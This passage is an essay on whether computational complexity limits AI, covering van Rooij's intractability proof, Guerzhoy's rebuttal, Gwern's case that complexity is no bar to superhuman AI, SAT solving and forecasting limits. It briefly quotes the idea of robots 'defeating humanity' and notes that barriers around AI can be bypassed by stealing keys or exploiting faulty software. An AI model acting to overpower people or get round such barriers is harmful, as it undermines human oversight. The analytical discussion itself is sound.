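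A problem is intractable if no polynomial-time method solves it. NP-hard problems are intractable only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time method. Almost all experts believe this, but nobody has proved it, so these limits, unlike Turing's theorem, rest on a conjecture.

Polynomial time is also only a rough guide to what is practical. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but it needs about 10³⁰ steps when n is 2.

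### Aaronson's case for complexity

In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson argued that complexity theory is more useful to the philosophy of mind than computability theory is. A big enough lookup table could pass a Turing test of limited length, so computability theory can show only that a passing program exists. But there are about 10¹⁴³¹ possible conversations of 1,000 characters using only the English alphabet and a space, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The remaining question is whether a program of manageable size and speed can pass.

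The same applies to knowledge. Someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic could in principle derive every theorem that follows from them, but nobody would say that person knows all those theorems. Explaining why requires considering how much work the derivations take.

I find this persuasive about which question to ask, but it doesn't answer it, because no theorem states how large or slow a program must be to converse like a person. Aaronson also doesn't think that P ≠ NP would separate people from machines. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he notes that it would limit all classical digital computers and plausibly brains too. He adds that to defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better imperfect shortcuts than ours.

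### A theorem about learning to behave like people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating human-like AI is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains a program to imitate people, and they define the task, which they call AI-by-Learning, as follows:

- **Given:** a limit K on the length of the program, and a way to draw samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s, described in n bits, with a behaviour that a person might show in it.
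- **Task:** find a program A, no longer than K, whose behaviour A(s) in a random situation satisfies

P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that people might show in situation s. The fraction is therefore the success rate of a random guess, which is 25% if people might show 4 of 16 possible behaviours. The margin ε(n) can be as small as 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n and situations of 1,000 bits, a success rate of 25.1% would be enough in this example. The training method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success is at least 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

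Van Rooij and colleagues also assume, in the engineer's favor, that her data contain no errors and that she can use any learning method, including future ones. They grant that human thought is computation, so a suitable program exists. Her only constraint is that the method must run in polynomial time.

Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Its samples are pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. We know in advance that one of these is true:

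- Some fast program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program of at most k bits predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss.

The problem is to determine which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved the hardness result that van Rooij and colleagues use here, allowing the translation between problems to use random numbers. Now suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. We could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

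1. Treat x as a situation and y as the behaviour, set K = k, and run M on the samples.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect predictor exists, each run of M has a reasonable chance of finding a useful program, so at least one of many runs will almost certainly succeed. If none exists, no program M returns can beat chance. Running M many times would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which hardly anyone believes is possible.

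Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy", which looks human but behaves wrongly in exponentially many situations. They also conclude that AGI is not inevitable.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the meaning of D changes during the proof. D first describes human behaviour, but in step 1, M receives samples from whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which may be unrelated to human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those samples, in which case it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

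The proof works if M must learn from every distribution that a fast program can sample from. It then shows that no fast method can learn from all of them, which was already well known. Van Rooij and colleagues gave the engineer such easy conditions that they present their theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy replies that they also made the task harder by requiring one method to learn from every such distribution.

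He illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof works unchanged and would show that nobody can train a program to classify these pictures, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even show that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

There is an even simpler reason the theorem cannot apply to human behaviour alone. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program produces human-like behaviour. If K is large enough to allow that program, a "learning method" that ignores the data and prints the program solves the problem at once. Nobody knows which program to print, just as nobody knows which of two trivial programs gives the right answer on Goldbach's conjecture. But the theorem does not measure how hard it is to find the program.

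Guerzhoy sees two main obstacles to repairing the proof. The first is defining human behaviour mathematically. The second is accounting for inductive biases, the assumptions that make a learning method favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, find patterns in photographs easily because their design suits images. A method with the right biases might learn human behaviour quickly even if it failed on most other distributions.

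A defender of the theorem could say that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes patterns that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in practice. The patterns may also be easy to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps that people write down, and the task becomes artificial if the data omit them. No learner can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but other people can't either, so this doesn't show that AI falls short of human ability.

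Guerzhoy does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. In their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest still rely on their result.

### Gwern's argument that complexity is no bar

Others accept that AGI may arrive but argue that complexity will stop it from achieving much more than people do. Gwern's example is the writer Ramez Naam, who supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern replies that the AI could reach 100% by copying itself, and that the calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing power.

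In Gwern's reconstruction, the general argument is that most tasks that need intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Doing so brings only slightly greater rewards, which never add up to much. He thinks every step of this argument is weak.

Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and most tasks require neither. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Researchers have still found the best route for a case with 85,900 cities, which has more than 10³⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible routes. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from shortening its route by such a small fraction.

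Designers can also change the problem. If a warehouse robot sees worse than a person does, it can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar case. A commenter objects that intelligence must eventually come down to searching through too many possibilities. The reply is that people design engines and computer chips without trying every combination of parts.

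Gwern argues that better code and hardware could let an AI handle problems twice or ten times as large as its rivals can. This is plausible when the computation required grows like n³. But if it grows like 2ⁿ, going from n = 50 to n = 100 takes about 10¹⁵ times as much computation, so shortcuts matter far more than speed.

Gwern's argument that small advantages accumulate doesn't depend on solving larger problems. Someone with a 60% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-five match about 68% of the time and a best-of-101 match about 98% of the time. Gwern's example is a chess program rated 3,358 playing Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882. The program's expected score is 94% per game, which he converts into a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match by ignoring draws. The rating gap is large, so the example shows how an advantage accumulates, but not how a small one does. He also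 mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few per cent of revenue, so saving 1 or 2% on routes could be decisive.

This reasoning fails where advantages do not accumulate or where a 1% advantage yields only a 1% gain. Gwern claims only that complexity classes by themselves provide little reason to expect a weak AI, not that a powerful one is certain.

### Satisfiability

SAT shows how far worst-case hardness can be from practical difficulty. Consider three conditions:

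- a or b
- not a, or c
- not a, or not c

A typical solver might try making a true. The second condition then requires c to be true and the third requires it to be false, so the solver records that a must be false, which rules out half of all assignments. The first condition then requires b to be true. In large formulas, each contradiction can give the solver a new condition that rules out a vast number of assignments.

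Gwern cites a satellite planning problem that becomes a SAT formula with nearly 20 million true-or-false variables and 70 million conditions. The number of rows in its truth table would have about six million digits. A planner found a solution in 14.5 seconds, excluding the time to write the formula, and never had to undo a choice.

Other formulas are too hard for these solvers, although people find them easy. One type encodes the claim that 20 pigeons can sit in 19 holes without sharing. People see at once that this is impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of proof ordinary solvers construct grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A program that can count avoids this difficulty, so a general reasoner benefits from having more than one method.

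Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, because a code that is hard to break only in the worst case would be useless. Keith Adams, writing in April 2026 for the investment firm Pebblebed, suggests that barriers around AI should rely on such problems too. This seems sensible for protecting a file or a password, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is secure. Attackers can avoid the hard problem by stealing keys, exploiting faulty software or tampering with hardware, a point Gwern makes about the US National Security Agency.

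### Long-range weather forecasting

Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how each one changes over a short period. Halving the width, depth and height of every cell produces eight times as many cells, and the time steps must also be half as long, so the work increases about sixteenfold. This growth is steep but polynomial, so complexity theorists class the calculation as tractable.

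More computing power still doesn't produce a detailed weather forecast for a particular day next month. Edward Lorenz showed in the 1960s that small errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast, and that errors at the smallest scales grow fastest. If halving the error once gained a day of useful forecast, halving it again gained half a day, then a quarter, and so on, no number of halvings would gain more than two days.

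Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measurements ten times as accurate would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by at most about five days, and put the ultimate limit at roughly two weeks. Better methods can still improve forecasts within that limit. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip. It was more accurate on most measures than the leading conventional system of the time.

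Better measurements and methods can therefore bring forecasts closer to the limit, but neither speed nor intelligence can supply details that nobody measured. An AGI would face this limit just as people do. It could still estimate the chance of a dry month, or make plans that work whether or not the month is dry.
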